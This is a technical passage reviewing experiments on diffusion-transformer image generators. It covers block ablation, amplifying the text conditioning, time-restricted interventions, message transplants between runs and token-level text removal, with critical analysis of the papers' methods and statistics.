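Li and colleagues tested three models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 38 blocks, FLUX.1-dev with 57 and Qwen-Image with 60. They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, with five seeds each. For each prompt and seed, each model generated a normal picture and three altered pictures per block: one with the block bypassed, one with its text state set to zero and one with its text state doubled. The three models together produced 468 pictures per prompt and seed, or nearly 1.5 million overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, answered yes/no questions about the pictures, and DINOv2 and CLIP supplied similarity scores.

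Bypassing one of the first six blocks or one of the last did the most harm, and bypassing a middle block usually had little effect. Zeroing the text state lowered the scores more than bypassing did, especially in blocks 0 to 20. Doubling the text state in some earlier blocks raised the scores for colour and spatial relations in all three models, though only slightly in Qwen-Image, which already scored high.

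Li and colleagues then chose a few blocks per attribute and amplified the text there by a factor of 1.5. For FLUX they picked blocks 2, 8, 14, 20 and 28 for colour, blocks 2, 7, 14, 20 and 27 for spatial relations, and blocks 32, 37, 45, 49 and 54 for counting. They selected blocks not just by gain but also to be roughly evenly spaced and not adjacent. The lists for colour and spatial relations are nearly identical, so they aren't evidence that the two attributes have separate blocks.

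Amplifying the chosen blocks raised the colour score from 0.7322 to 0.7804 in FLUX, from 0.7284 to 0.8052 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and from 0.8554 to 0.8677 in Qwen-Image. Twelve people each compared 100 pairs of FLUX pictures and preferred the amplified version overall in 770 of 1,200 judgements. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, the HPSv2 score fell slightly, from 29.29 to 28.95.

The evidence on counting is weaker. Amplifying the whole text in the later blocks lowered the counting score in all three models, on both T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. The score rose slightly only when Li and colleagues amplified just the relevant phrase, such as "two apples". GenEval's counting task has 80 prompts with four pictures each, so its gains amount to one more correct picture out of 320 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, two for FLUX and one for Qwen-Image. These gains are too small to show that later blocks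 control the number of objects.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on attributes they had not used to choose the blocks. With it, FLUX got 160 of 300 lighting prompts right, up from 146, and 217 of 300 art style prompts, up from 197. They conclude that the chosen blocks process text in general rather than one attribute each. This fits the data better than their other suggestion, that individual blocks matter more for some attributes than for others.

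The blocks that matter most when bypassed may not be the best ones to amplify. Avrahami and colleagues' ranking has ten vital layers in FLUX, but only two of them, layers 2 and 28, are among the five that Li and colleagues chose for colour. When Li and colleagues added their amplification to Stable Flow, the editing method built on that ranking, similarity to the new prompt rose from 35.26 to 36.20 and similarity to the source picture hardly changed.

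The bypass results were also used to speed up generation. Removing blocks 30, 40 and 50 from FLUX and skipping guidance at some steps cut the time per picture from 36.8 to 31.7 seconds, while the HPSv2 score fell from 29.05 to 28.84. Because both changes were made together, the result doesn't show the effect of removing the three blocks alone.

### Is losing the text worse than losing a block?

Li and colleagues conclude that these models depend more on the text condition than on any single block, because zeroing had the stronger effect. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how long the zeroing lasts.

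Their equation scales the text states c and joins the result to the image tokens "as the input of following blocks", which suggests that the altered state continues through the network. If so, zeroing at block 10 erases everything the text stream has accumulated up to that point, and the only text information left for blocks 10 to 56 of FLUX is what the image tokens have already absorbed and pass back. Bypassing block 10 removes only that block's updates and leaves the text available to the other 56 blocks.

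In that case, we would expect zeroing to do more harm. This would also explain the pattern over depth. Zeroing at an early block removes the text from more blocks than zeroing at a late one, so the harm should shrink with depth even if every block used the text equally.

The reported scaling effects are large, so the factor must either stay in the residual stream or act after layer normalisation. Multiplying only a copy of the state just before normalisation by 0.7 or 1.5 would have changed almost nothing. Zeroing the text state and recording it at the next block would show which, because the original content will be missing there if the change persists. Another check is to double the text state at one block in one run, and halve all text updates from that block onwards in another. If the factor stays in the residual stream, the two runs should produce the same picture apart from rounding.

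A fairer comparison with a bypass would withhold the text from only one block. The researcher stops the image tokens from attending to text in that block, lets the text stream continue unchanged, and restores normal attention in the next block. This removes part of what the bypass removes, so the difference between the two results indicates how much of the block's contribution doesn't come directly from the text.

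The choice of measure also matters. Losing the text can leave a sharp picture of the wrong thing, while Avrahami and colleagues found that bypassing block 0 of FLUX leaves noise. Questions about whether the apple is red detect the first failure well but don't separate it from the second. A measure of image quality could reverse the ranking of the two interventions.

Zeroing the text states also leaves FLUX's pooled prompt embedding in place. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov et al., 2026) notes that some recent models drop this embedding and receive the prompt only through attention, so the same zeroing removes more of the prompt from those models than from FLUX.

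### How much the choice of blocks contributed

To test their selection, Li and colleagues amplified the text in five random blocks of FLUX and, separately, in all 57:

| Score | Normal | Chosen blocks | Five random blocks | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.7322 | 0.7804 | 0.7624 | 0.2360 |
| Shape | 0.4908 | 0.5482 | 0.5072 | 0.2736 |
| Texture | 0.6490 | 0.6980 | 0.6492 | 0.2581 |
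| Position in the picture | 0.2935 | 0.3280 | 0.3119 | 0.0495 |
| Number | 0.5877 | 0.5860 | 0.5842 | 0.2448 |

The random blocks achieved 63% of the selected blocks' gain in colour, 53% in position and 29% in shape. Much of the colour improvement seems to come from amplifying the text in a few blocks, regardless of which ones. Texture gives the strongest evidence that the selection matters, because the random blocks produced almost no gain there.

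Even so, this is only one random set of five out of about 4.2 million, and a single control set can't give a p-value below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 sets, or roughly 19,000 pictures for the colour prompts.

The control sets should also match the chosen blocks in depth. All five colour blocks lie between 2 and 28, while a random draw from 57 blocks will usually include some later ones. If the scaling persists, amplifying at block 2 changes the balance of old and new content for nearly the whole network, but at block 50 only for the last few blocks. The chosen set could then outperform the random sets because it starts early. Random sets drawn from blocks 0 to 28 would test whether the chosen blocks are better than other blocks in that range.

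A second experiment raises the question of how many blocks the method needs. The shape score in FLUX was 0.4720 at baseline, 0.5159 with one amplified block, 0.5181 with three, 0.5254 with five, 0.5201 with seven and 0.4919 with nine. Amplifying one block gave 82% of the gain from amplifying five. Amplifying each of the 57 blocks alone on the same prompts would show where this one ranks, and would test the selection more directly than another set of five.

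The collapse with all blocks amplified is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to excessive enhancement that disrupts the features. If the amplification carries over from block to block, a factor of 1.5 compounds to about 10¹⁰ over 57 blocks. Updates from later blocks would be negligible next to a state that large, so the text stream would barely change from its early content. The number format could make the problem worse. *transformer flux*, a modified copy of FLUX's code, clips states at ±65,504 when it runs in float16, and a value of 1 would reach that limit after 28 amplifications. The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has a far larger range but only two or three significant digits, so small updates would be lost to rounding.

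The comparison therefore changed both the number of blocks and the total amplification. A factor of 1.036 in every block would compound to the same 7.6 as 1.5 in five blocks. If that also ruined the pictures, the problem would be amplifying the wrong blocks, but if it worked as well as amplifying the chosen five, the collapse would have come from too much total amplification.

### Learned factors for every block, token and step

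*Diff-Aid* (2026), from the same research group, replaces the hand-picked factor with a learned one. A small added network takes the text states as input and outputs a separate coefficient α, between −1 and 1, for each token in every block at every denoising step. The multiplier is 1 + α, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The generator's weights stay fixed while the added network trains on 77,252 captioned pictures that people had preferred. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty on large coefficients.

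The paper attributes the effect to the coefficients changing the text keys and values that image tokens read. However, its attention equation normalises the text states before computing keys and values. A factor applied before the normalisation would leave both unchanged, and its effect would come from the altered balance in the residual stream. A factor applied after it would change the values directly. The results are the same in either case, but their interpretation depends on where the factor is applied.

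A series of controls on FLUX, with a smaller version of the added network, separates several ingredients:

| Text scaling in FLUX | HPSv3 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.42 | 0.676 |
| Fixed factor of 1.5 in five blocks | 10.57 | 0.683 |
| Learned, without the negative coefficients | 10.72 | 0.692 |
| Learned, with all coefficients | 10.82 | 0.709 |

The fixed factor applied to blocks 1, 15, 36, 41 and 48, which had large coefficients in the learned pattern. None of these is among TexTailor's five colour blocks, yet both sets improved FLUX, though on different measures. This result and the gain from random blocks make it less likely that TexTailor found the only blocks where stronger text helps.

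The row without negative coefficients suggests that weakening some tokens also helps. But the researchers set those coefficients to zero after training, when the remaining ones had already adapted to them. A network trained with only positive coefficients might do better than 0.692.

The learned coefficients are largest in blocks 1 to 3 and 41 to 52 of FLUX, and in blocks 2 to 4 and 30 to 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5. These may be the blocks where the models use text most, but the coefficients alone don't establish that. The coefficients also decline with a token's position in the prompt, as expected when most prompts fill 50 to 200 of FLUX's 512 positions and the rest are padding.

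However, training favored any scaling that reduced the error on attractive pictures, whether or not it reflected what a block normally does. A single coefficient can also be misleading if its scaling carries over into later blocks. A factor of 1.5 in one block and 2/3 in the next cancel for everything that comes later, so a positive coefficient followed by a negative one may have almost no lasting effect. Setting a block's coefficient to zero and measuring the change in the picture would show what that coefficient contributes.

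Part of the gain is in how the pictures look rather than how well they follow the prompt. With four denoising steps, *Diff-Aid* raised FLUX's HPSv3 score from 5.07 to 8.54 and an aesthetic score, which mainly rates the look of a picture, from 5.95 to 6.62. At 50 steps, the HPSv3 score rose only from 11.07 to 11.41. The training pictures alone don't explain the improvement, since ordinary fine-tuning with small added matrices on the same data reached an HPSv3 score of only 10.43 at the default number of steps.

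The strongest evidence that it matters where scaling is applied comes from removing one kind of variation at a time. The full-size version scored 10.84 on HPSv3, compared with 10.42 for FLUX with no scaling. Using the same added network for all blocks lowered the score to 9.58, and giving all tokens the same coefficient lowered it to 10.28, both worse than no scaling. Averaging the coefficients over the denoising steps lowered it to 10.46, so nearly all of the gain from these coefficients depended on scaling the text differently at different steps. A factor trained to stay constant across steps might keep more of the gain.

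## Restricting an intervention to part of the denoising process

The *Diff-Aid* result suggests that the same change can help at some steps and do nothing, or do harm, at others. To find out when a module matters, researchers silence it for only part of the run. They can choose the steps in three ways:

| Steps with the module silenced | Question | What an unchanged picture can mean |
|---|---|---|
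| From step s to the end | Does the generator still need the module? | The module had done its work before step s |
| From the start up to step s | Can the generator recover? | The remaining steps are enough to make up the loss |
| A window from step a to step b | When does the module act? | The module did nothing there, or other steps made up for it |

The first design suits engineers who want to drop attention heads late in a run. The second suits researchers who want to stop a generator from copying a training image before the copy forms.

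The three designs can give conflicting results. For example, suppose a module must be active for any four consecutive steps of a 28-step run to make a cube red, after which the cube stays red. Silencing the module from step 5 onwards changes nothing, which suggests that only the start matters, but silencing it up to step 24 also changes nothing, which suggests that only the end matters. Silencing it in any seven-step window has no effect either. Yet silencing it at all 28 steps removes the colour. Every time-restricted test therefore needs a comparison run with the module silenced throughout.

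One can check for such redundancy by silencing the module in steps 1 to 14 and, in a separate run, in steps 15 to 28, then comparing the sum of the two effects with the effect of silencing it in all 28. If the sum is smaller, the module's activity in either half can partly make up for its absence in the other. If the sum is larger, the module is needed in both halves.

### Carry-over between steps

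A change made at one step alters the latent that every later step receives. Suppose the intervention shifts the velocity by δ at step j. The sampler subtracts h_j times the velocity, so the latent changes by −h_jδ. If J_k is the derivative of the velocity with respect to the latent at step k, the change in the final latent is roughly

−(I − h_K J_K) ⋯ (I − h_{j+1} J_{j+1}) h_j δ

Each later step contributes one factor to this product. If every factor were 1.1, a deviation introduced at step 3 of 28 would grow almost elevenfold by the end, and one introduced at step 26 would grow by about a fifth. If every factor were 0.9, the early deviation would shrink to 7% of its size and the late one to 81%. A module that contributes equally at every step can therefore seem more important early or late, depending on whether the network amplifies or shrinks deviations. A trained network may well amplify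 some, such as a shift in where the cube will stand, and correct others, such as a stray speck.

Late changes also have less time to act. In the notation of Stable Diffusion 3, where t falls from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), a constant velocity shift δ applied from time t to the end directly moves the final latent by only t times δ. A shift that starts at t = 0.2 therefore has a fifth of the direct effect it would have over the whole run.

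To exclude carry-over, you can save the latents from a normal run and compare the velocities with and without the module at those latents. This comparison doesn't show whether the module's contribution matters for the finished picture.

Very narrow windows can miss effects that build up over steps. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) switched classifier-free guidance on or off at individual steps. These tests consistently underestimated the harm guidance did over many consecutive steps, so it is worth testing several window widths.

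Saved latents also reduce the compute needed for the first two designs. A run with the module silenced from step 15 onwards is identical to the normal run until then, so it can start from the latent saved at that point. Testing all 28 starting points this way takes 406 denoising steps per prompt instead of 784. For the second design, the researcher saves the latents of a fully silenced run and starts a new run from each one with the module switched back on.

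### Why a step number is not enough

A step number is a position in the sampler's list of noise levels, and samplers use different lists. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give the rule for two of their models, with σ as the standard deviation of the noise:

σ_i = (σ_max^(1/ρ) + i/(N − 1) · (σ_min^(1/ρ) − σ_max^(1/ρ)))^ρ

The Stable Diffusion XL experiments use 32 steps and ρ = 3, which gives noise levels of 14.61, 13.41, 12.28 and so on down to 0.03, then zero. After 16 steps the noise level is about 2.4. Setting ρ to 7, the value used for another model, would lower it to about 1.2 with the same network and number of steps.

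Models like Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX often use a shift c, which replaces an evenly spaced time t with

t′ = ct / (1 + (c − 1)t)

Without a shift, the first 8 of 40 steps take the latent from t = 1 to t = 0.80. With c = 3, a common setting for these models, they take it only to t = 0.92. The first 20% of steps then cover just 8% of the time range, and the latent is still almost all noise at the end of them.

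Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that their best window, measured in noise levels, stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps. Reports of time-restricted experiments should therefore give the noise level at both ends of the window, along with the sampler, the number of steps and any shift. For flow models, t/(1 − t) gives the ratio of noise to image, which makes comparison with σ easier.

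Even noise levels don't transfer perfectly between resolutions. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (Esteves and Makadia, 2026) explains that higher-resolution images have more energy at low frequencies, so it takes more noise to destroy them.

Step counters in code can also be wrong. The Heun sampler that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used normally calls the network twice per step, so a hook that counts each call as a step would end an intervention meant to last eight steps after only four.

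### Earlier experiments with text and guidance

Researchers tried removing the text for part of a run before they did the same with single modules. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2022 the team that built the eDiff-I generator switched prompts during generation and found that the model responded more to the text in early steps.

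Liu and colleagues compared the first two designs in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 25 steps, replacing the prompt with an empty one either after step 10 or before it. For a prompt about an astronaut on a horse, removing the text after step 10 hardly changed the picture, but removing it before step 10 changed it a lot. On a standard set of captioned photographs, late removal slightly improved the FID, while early removal gave a worse FID than normal generation without guidance.

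Liu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention is almost irrelevant in the later phase, but their experiment removed guidance as well as cross-attention's access to the prompt. Guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt, and an empty prompt leaves no difference to amplify. FID also doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt, and they report that their finished method can slightly reduce that match.

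TGATE stores each cross-attention layer's output at a chosen step, averaged over the two guidance branches, and reuses it for the rest of the run instead of removing cross-attention. This tests whether the output still needs updating, but not whether the generator still needs the output at all. The step after which outputs can safely be reused varies. In PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, reusing them after step 15 changed the FID from 9.65 to 9.55, but reusing them after step 10 raised it to 11.27. In Stable Diffusion XL, TGATE improved the FID with two samplers and slightly worsened it with a third.

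Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conditioned the model at every step but applied guidance at only some of them. For a large ImageNet model, applying guidance at only 6 of 32 steps, with noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61, improved the FID from 1.81 to 1.40. Guidance at high noise levels pushed the images towards a few standard compositions. The early steps can therefore be where the prompt has the most influence and where amplifying it reduces variety the most.

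### Transplanting messages between runs

In an MMDiT, text tokens also attend to the image. In *Images Talk Back*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigate whether this helps the generator correct mistakes or makes it keep them. If the prompt is "an apple and an orange" but the half-formed image contains only an apple, the text tokens could absorb information about that incomplete scene, and later blocks would then use those tokens to update the image.

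They split the attention output of the text tokens into two sums:

O_text = A_(text→text) V_text + A_(image→text) V_image

The second sum is the image-to-text message. It changes the text states that later blocks receive, but only within one denoising step, because the next step starts again from the text encoder's output. It can affect later steps only through the latent.

The main experiment used 400 pairs of runs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. The runs in a pair had the same prompt but different seeds, and one succeeded where the other failed, according to GenEval or T2I-CompBench. Yang and colleagues recorded the messages of the successful run at all 40 steps and in every joint-attention block. They then generated the failed picture again from its own starting noise, with the recorded messages in place of its own. They also ran the transplant in reverse and added several controls.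 In the table, a share of 0.5 means an equal mix of the old and new messages:

| Transplanted message | Share | Steps | Changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text, success into failure | 1 | 1–40 | 270 of 400 rescued |
| Image-to-text, success into failure | 0.5 | 1–40 | 207 of 400 rescued |
| Random, matched in size | 0.5 | 1–40 | 5 of 400 rescued |
| Image-to-text, failure into another failure | 1 | 1–40 | 38 of 200 rescued |
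| Text-to-image, success into failure | 1 | 1–40 | 74 of 400 rescued |
| Text-to-image, success into failure | 1 | 1–8 | 151 of 400 rescued |
| Image-to-text, failure into success | 1 | 1–40 | 242 of 400 disrupted |

The random messages belong beside the half-strength transplant, where the rescue rates are 1.3% and 51.8%. The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the rescues. The failed donors are a stricter control because their messages come from real runs. They rescued 19.0% of failures, compared with 67.5% for successful donors, so much of the effect depends on what was in the donor's picture. (If the pairs of failures came from harder prompts, the gap overstates this.)

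Silencing the messages would have shown whether pictures improve on average without them, but not whether a message from a good picture has a different effect from a message from a bad one. A transplant also uses values that the network produces in normal operation, which avoids the main objection to zeroing. But it shows only that the donor's messages are sufficient to change the outcome. The failed run may have had other ways to recover, and because the transplant covers all blocks, it doesn't locate the effect in any one of them. A rescued picture might also be close to a copy of the donor's. Measuring its DINO similarity to the donor and to the original failure would show how much of the donor's scene transferred.

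To find out when the messages matter, Yang and colleagues limited the transplant to eight-step windows. Transplanting only during steps 1 to 8 rescued roughly 180 of 400, about two-thirds as many as transplanting over the full schedule. Transplants in late windows rarely changed the outcome.

The choice of window also affects the comparison between the two directions. Transplanting image-to-text messages rescued 3.6 times as many pictures as transplanting text-to-image messages over all 40 steps, but only about 1.2 times as many over the first eight. Continuing the text-to-image transplant after step 8 halved its success, perhaps because these messages belong to particular image positions and the two pictures had different layouts by then.

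### Scaling the messages in both directions

A transplant shows that the messages carry relevant content, but not whether a generator would do better with weaker ones. Yang and colleagues first examined this at single steps, using a separate set of 400 pairs. At each latent of an unmodified failed run, they computed how the velocity would change if the message became slightly weaker, and compared the direction of that change with the direction of the change caused by a successful donor's message. The two directions were more similar than in a control with random messages, in both models and at all stages of the run, but they could still differ, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

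They then tested both signs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At each of the first 20% of steps, the network made a second prediction with the message multiplied by 1 + d, and the sampler extrapolated away from it:

v̂ = v + ω(v − v_strengthened)

The experiment also tested the opposite sign by multiplying the message by 1 − d instead. Across four values of d and three of ω, all twelve settings that suppressed the message raised the GenEval score above the normal 0.3481, and all twelve opposite settings lowered it. This pattern is evidence against general damage.

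However, "suppressing" is not quite accurate for every setting. By the paper's first-order approximation, the extrapolation is equivalent to multiplying the message by 1 − ωd. This factor ranges from 0.8 down to −1, and in four of the twelve settings it is negative, which reverses the message. The other eight settings also improved the score, so the result doesn't depend on those four.

### Does a better score confirm the mechanism?

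The finished method, Semantic Feedback Guidance, also weakens the text-to-image message in the second prediction, so extrapolating away from that prediction strengthens the text's influence. Adding it to ordinary guidance raised FLUX's GenEval score from 0.6661 to 0.7479. The counting score rose from 0.6458 to 0.8167 and the position score from 0.1850 to 0.3033. The reported standard deviation between seeds is about 0.003, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. These tests used a version of FLUX modified to use ordinary guidance, with 28 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5, whereas the transplants used 40 steps and no guidance.

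The gain shows that the method works, but other explanations would predict a gain too. Extrapolating away from almost any worse prediction can improve a picture. Yang and colleagues compared their method with two that make the second prediction worse by disrupting attention, all without ordinary guidance:

| How the second prediction differs | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| No second prediction | 0.3294 | 0.3604 |
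| Attention smoothed across the image | 0.5322 | 0.5548 |
| Attention between tokens removed | 0.5604 | 0.4866 |
| Image-to-text message strengthened | 0.5621 | 0.6277 |
| Text-to-image message weakened | 0.4678 | 0.4471 |
| Both messages changed | 0.5811 | 0.6853 |

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, strengthening the image-to-text message worked no better than removing attention between tokens, a method not specific to feedback. The FLUX result supports the feedback explanation more clearly.

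Another possible explanation is that the messages dilute the prompt. As the text states absorb more image information, the original words make up a smaller share of them, whatever the picture contains. A rival method that restores text features from early blocks raised FLUX's score to 0.6975, which would fit this explanation. The transplants suggest that dilution isn't the only effect, since messages from successful and failed donors should dilute the prompt about equally. But the transplants don't show which effect produces the gain in the guidance experiment.

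Replacing each message with its average over many pictures at the same noise level could separate the two. The average would dilute the prompt about as much but would not carry the current picture's mistakes. If the score still rose, those mistakes were probably the problem.

Yang and colleagues also used existing classifiers to predict from the text states whether an object is missing. Of 371 runs with a sustained warning, 359 ended in failure, and suppressing the messages corrected 247 of those. The figure of 359 out of 371 overstates the classifiers' accuracy, because the warning rule compared each failed run with its successful partner. On a new seed without that comparison, one threshold detected 41% of single-object failures and falsely flagged 18% of successes.

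The timing results also depend on the intervention. In 85 pairs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, suppression rescued 59 failures when applied in steps 1 to 10, 51 when applied in steps 10 to 25, and 69 when applied throughout. At least 25 failures could therefore be rescued in either window. The late transplants had suggested that the outcome was mostly settled by the later window, but this suppression was strong (the approximation puts the factor at −2.2) and lasted 16 steps instead of eight, so it may have corrected errors that a milder change no longer could.

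Ordinary guidance followed a different pattern. In FLUX, applying it at all 28 steps instead of only the first 10 raised the GenEval score from 0.5675 to 0.6487. Liu and colleagues, however, saw little change when they removed text and guidance after step 10 of 25. The models and measures differ, and step 10 may not correspond to the same noise level in both.

### Blanking the inputs and blending in a source image

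Zhou, Wei and Yu (2025), in *Scale Your Instructions*, removed all the conditioning at once from OmniGen, a model that takes text and pictures in one sequence and can edit an image according to instructions. At different points in a 50-step run, they replaced the input picture with a white one and the instruction with padding. Doing this after step 20 had little visible effect.

The evidence is a row of images without a numerical measure. Zhou and colleagues blanked the picture and the instruction together, so it also doesn't show whether the model stops needing both at the same time. Four runs for each starting point (normal, picture blanked, instruction blanked, both blanked) would separate their effects. A white picture could itself make the result paler, so an unrelated photograph would be a useful second replacement. Zhou and colleagues applied their own method, which strengthens neglected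 instructions, only in the first 20 steps.

Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, give numbers for a sliding window in image editing. Their model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, processes the tokens of the source picture alongside those of the new one. In blocks 30 to 44, they replaced 30% of the new picture's keys and values with those of the source picture, so that the edit would preserve more of it. They tried this on 100 edits with 28 steps:

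| Steps with blending | Similarity to the instruction | Similarity to the source | Average of the two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2193 | 0.5565 | 0.3879 | |
| First seven (0 to 7) | 0.2206 | 0.5838 | 0.4022 | 3.7% |
| Second seven (7 to 14) | 0.2188 | 0.5582 | 0.3885 | 0.2% |
| Third seven (14 to 21) | 0.2187 | 0.5582 | 0.3884 | 0.1% |
| Last seven (21 to 28) | 0.2194 | 0.5579 | 0.3886 | 0.2% |
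| All 28 | 0.2203 | 0.5852 | 0.4028 | 3.8% |

The first seven steps account for almost all of the gain, but about 95% of that gain is greater similarity to the source picture. Similarity is a doubtful measure of editing, because a model that ignores the instruction scores very well on it. When Li and Ye blended in blocks 0 to 14 or 45 to 59 instead, the average rose to 0.49 and 0.51 because the model returned near-copies of the source. They inspected the pictures themselves but had no other human ratings.

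The size of the intervention probably varied as well. At the first step the new picture is pure noise, so its keys and values may differ greatly from the source's. By the last steps, the unedited parts of the two pictures look alike, and replacing 30% of one with the other may change very little. The late bands could show no effect because the intervention had become small. Recording the norm of the change at each step would show whether it shrank, and rescaling the late changes to match the early ones would test whether that explains the missing effect.

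### Layout early, detail late

These experiments seem to agree with a common description of diffusion models, in which early steps fix the layout and late steps add the detail. Part of this order follows from the noise itself. Natural images have most of their power in coarse patterns, while the added noise is equally strong at all frequencies. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports that latents have a similar spectrum. If P(f) is an image's power at frequency f, the signal-to-noise ratio at time t is

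(1 − t)² P(f) / (t² · noise power)

Suppose that P(f) falls with the square of the frequency, and that a pattern with one cycle across the picture is as strong as the noise when t/(1 − t) = 16. The corresponding ratio for f cycles is then 16/f. For a 40-step run:

| Cycles across the picture | Time t when signal equals noise | Steps completed, no shift | Steps completed, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
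| 1 | 0.94 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 4 | 11 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 20 | 30 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 32 | 37 |

Noise hides fine detail until late in the run, whatever the network's modules do. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) argues that the network can recover only frequencies that stand out enough from the noise, so it has to work from coarse to fine. Even a module that does the same thing at every step would therefore mostly affect layout when silenced early and texture when silenced late, so this result is not evidence that the module switches from handling layout to handling detail.

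Generating good images doesn't require this frequency order, either. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model trained with noise that degrades all frequencies at the same rate, and its FID was on par with that of the standard process on common image benchmarks. Silencing modules by time window in such a model would directly test whether the order explains the effect of early windows. If early windows still determined which objects appear, the frequency order of the noise couldn't be the reason.

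Frequency also doesn't explain everything in the timing data. Whether a picture contains an orange doesn't depend only on coarse patterns, and the spectrum alone doesn't predict that the text will have most influence early. *TSGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that image tokens attended much more to text in the early steps than later, but less so when the prompt's format differed from the training captions. (The paper calls this "image-to-text attention", although the information flows from text to image, the opposite of Yang and colleagues' image-to-text message.) The plots cover three pairs of prompts and record attention without intervening on it, so they don't show that the early attention is needed.

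There is less evidence for the second half of the description, that detail comes late. Neither GenEval nor DINO similarity is a good test for lost texture, so late interventions could have changed texture in many of these experiments without affecting the reported scores. Liu and colleagues found that reusing old self-attention outputs harmed quality more in late steps than in early ones, but we can't tell from FID alone whether the loss was in detail. Testing the claim would require interventions of the same size at each noise level, with layout and texture measured separately in every window, for example by comparing object outlines for layout and the high-frequency part of the picture for texture.

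## Removing the text conditioning token by token

Most of the experiments so far changed a module or the text as a whole. To find out what a single word contributes, researchers remove that word's influence and keep the rest of the prompt. If the cube in "a red cube on a blue sphere" loses its colour without "red", the generator was relying on that word. There are several ways to remove a word, though, and each leaves something behind:

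| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word and encode the prompt again | The word and its traces in other tokens | Anything the other words imply |
| Replace its encoder output with a padding vector | The word's own vector | Traces in other tokens and in any pooled vector |
| Mask it in attention | All direct reading of the token in the masked layers | The same traces |
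| Zero its key | The match between the token and each query | The token's value, now with a score of 0 |
| Zero its value | The token's contribution to the average | Its attention weight, which now adds nothing |

Deleting the word is the most thorough method, but its results are hard to interpret. The encoder receives a new prompt, "a cube on a blue sphere", in which every later word is one position earlier and the other words' vectors may have changed. If the sphere looks different, the cause may be the new vector for "sphere" rather than the missing word. The other four methods keep the original encoding and change one token in it.

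### Why masking and zeroing disagree

In the earlier softmax example, an image token had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "red", "cube" and "sphere". Let their values be the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and suppose we want to remove "red", the first token:

| Change to the first token | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.42 |
| Zero its value | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.76 |
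| Mask it | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 2.27 |
| Zero its key | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 2.00 |

Zeroing the value lowers the output and masking raises it, although both supposedly remove the same token. They differ because only masking takes the token out of the softmax, which then shares out its weight among the others. Let p be the token's normal weight, v its value, and m the average of the other tokens after masking. The normal output is pv + (1 − p)m, and the two interventions give

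zero value: (1 − p)m
mask: m

When a token receives about two thirds of the attention (p ≈ 2/3), zeroing its value gives an output only about a third as large as masking the token does. At p = 0.01 the two outputs would differ by 1%, so the choice between zeroing and masking matters most for tokens that receive a lot of attention, such as attention sinks.

Masking a token and zeroing its value also test different things. Masking changes the output by p(m − v), which is zero if the token's value v equals m, the average of the other tokens' values. Zeroing changes the output by −pv, so it can shrink the output even when the token adds nothing distinctive.

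Zeroing a token's key is a poor way to remove a word because it sets the attention score to 0, so the token keeps some weight and its value still enters the average. If the original score was −3, the exponentiated score rises about twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1, which strengthens the word's influence.

Papers sometimes use "masking" to mean multiplying the attention weights by zero after the softmax. This has the same effect as zeroing the value vector, so readers should check whether the code applies the mask before or after the softmax.

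Zeroing the text vector itself has a different effect. In cross-attention, keys and values are learned linear projections of the text embedding, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes. If these projections add no constant, a zero vector produces a zero key and value, and the output in the example is 1.79. A padding vector has its own key and value. If its score were −1 and its value 2, the output would be 2.24.

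Masking is usually the clearest choice for testing one layer or one time window. When testing what the encoder's vector contributes to the whole run, replacing it with a padding vector has the advantage that the generator received many padding vectors during training.

### What the encoder puts into padding

A word in the prompt affects other vectors as well as its own. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the example "An image of Church", where CLIP's vector for "Church" also carries weak information from the surrounding words. The paper uses this to explain why erasing one concept slightly disturbs others.

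The padding tokens that fill unused text positions can also hold such traces. Language models normally ignore these tokens, but an image generator can use them like any other token.

*Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether they matter. The researchers encoded each prompt normally and also encoded a sequence made only of padding, which gave them blank padding vectors that no prompt had influenced. They then generated pictures from two mixtures. One kept the vectors of the prompt's words and replaced its padding with blank padding. The other kept the prompt's own padding and replaced the words. They used 500 prompts with ten seeds each and measured KID, a distance between two sets of pictures that is more reliable than FID for small sets. Lower values mean that the pictures resemble those from the full prompt:

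| Model | Text encoder during image training | KID, words kept | KID, padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the generator | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted for the generator | 7.37 | 0.48 |

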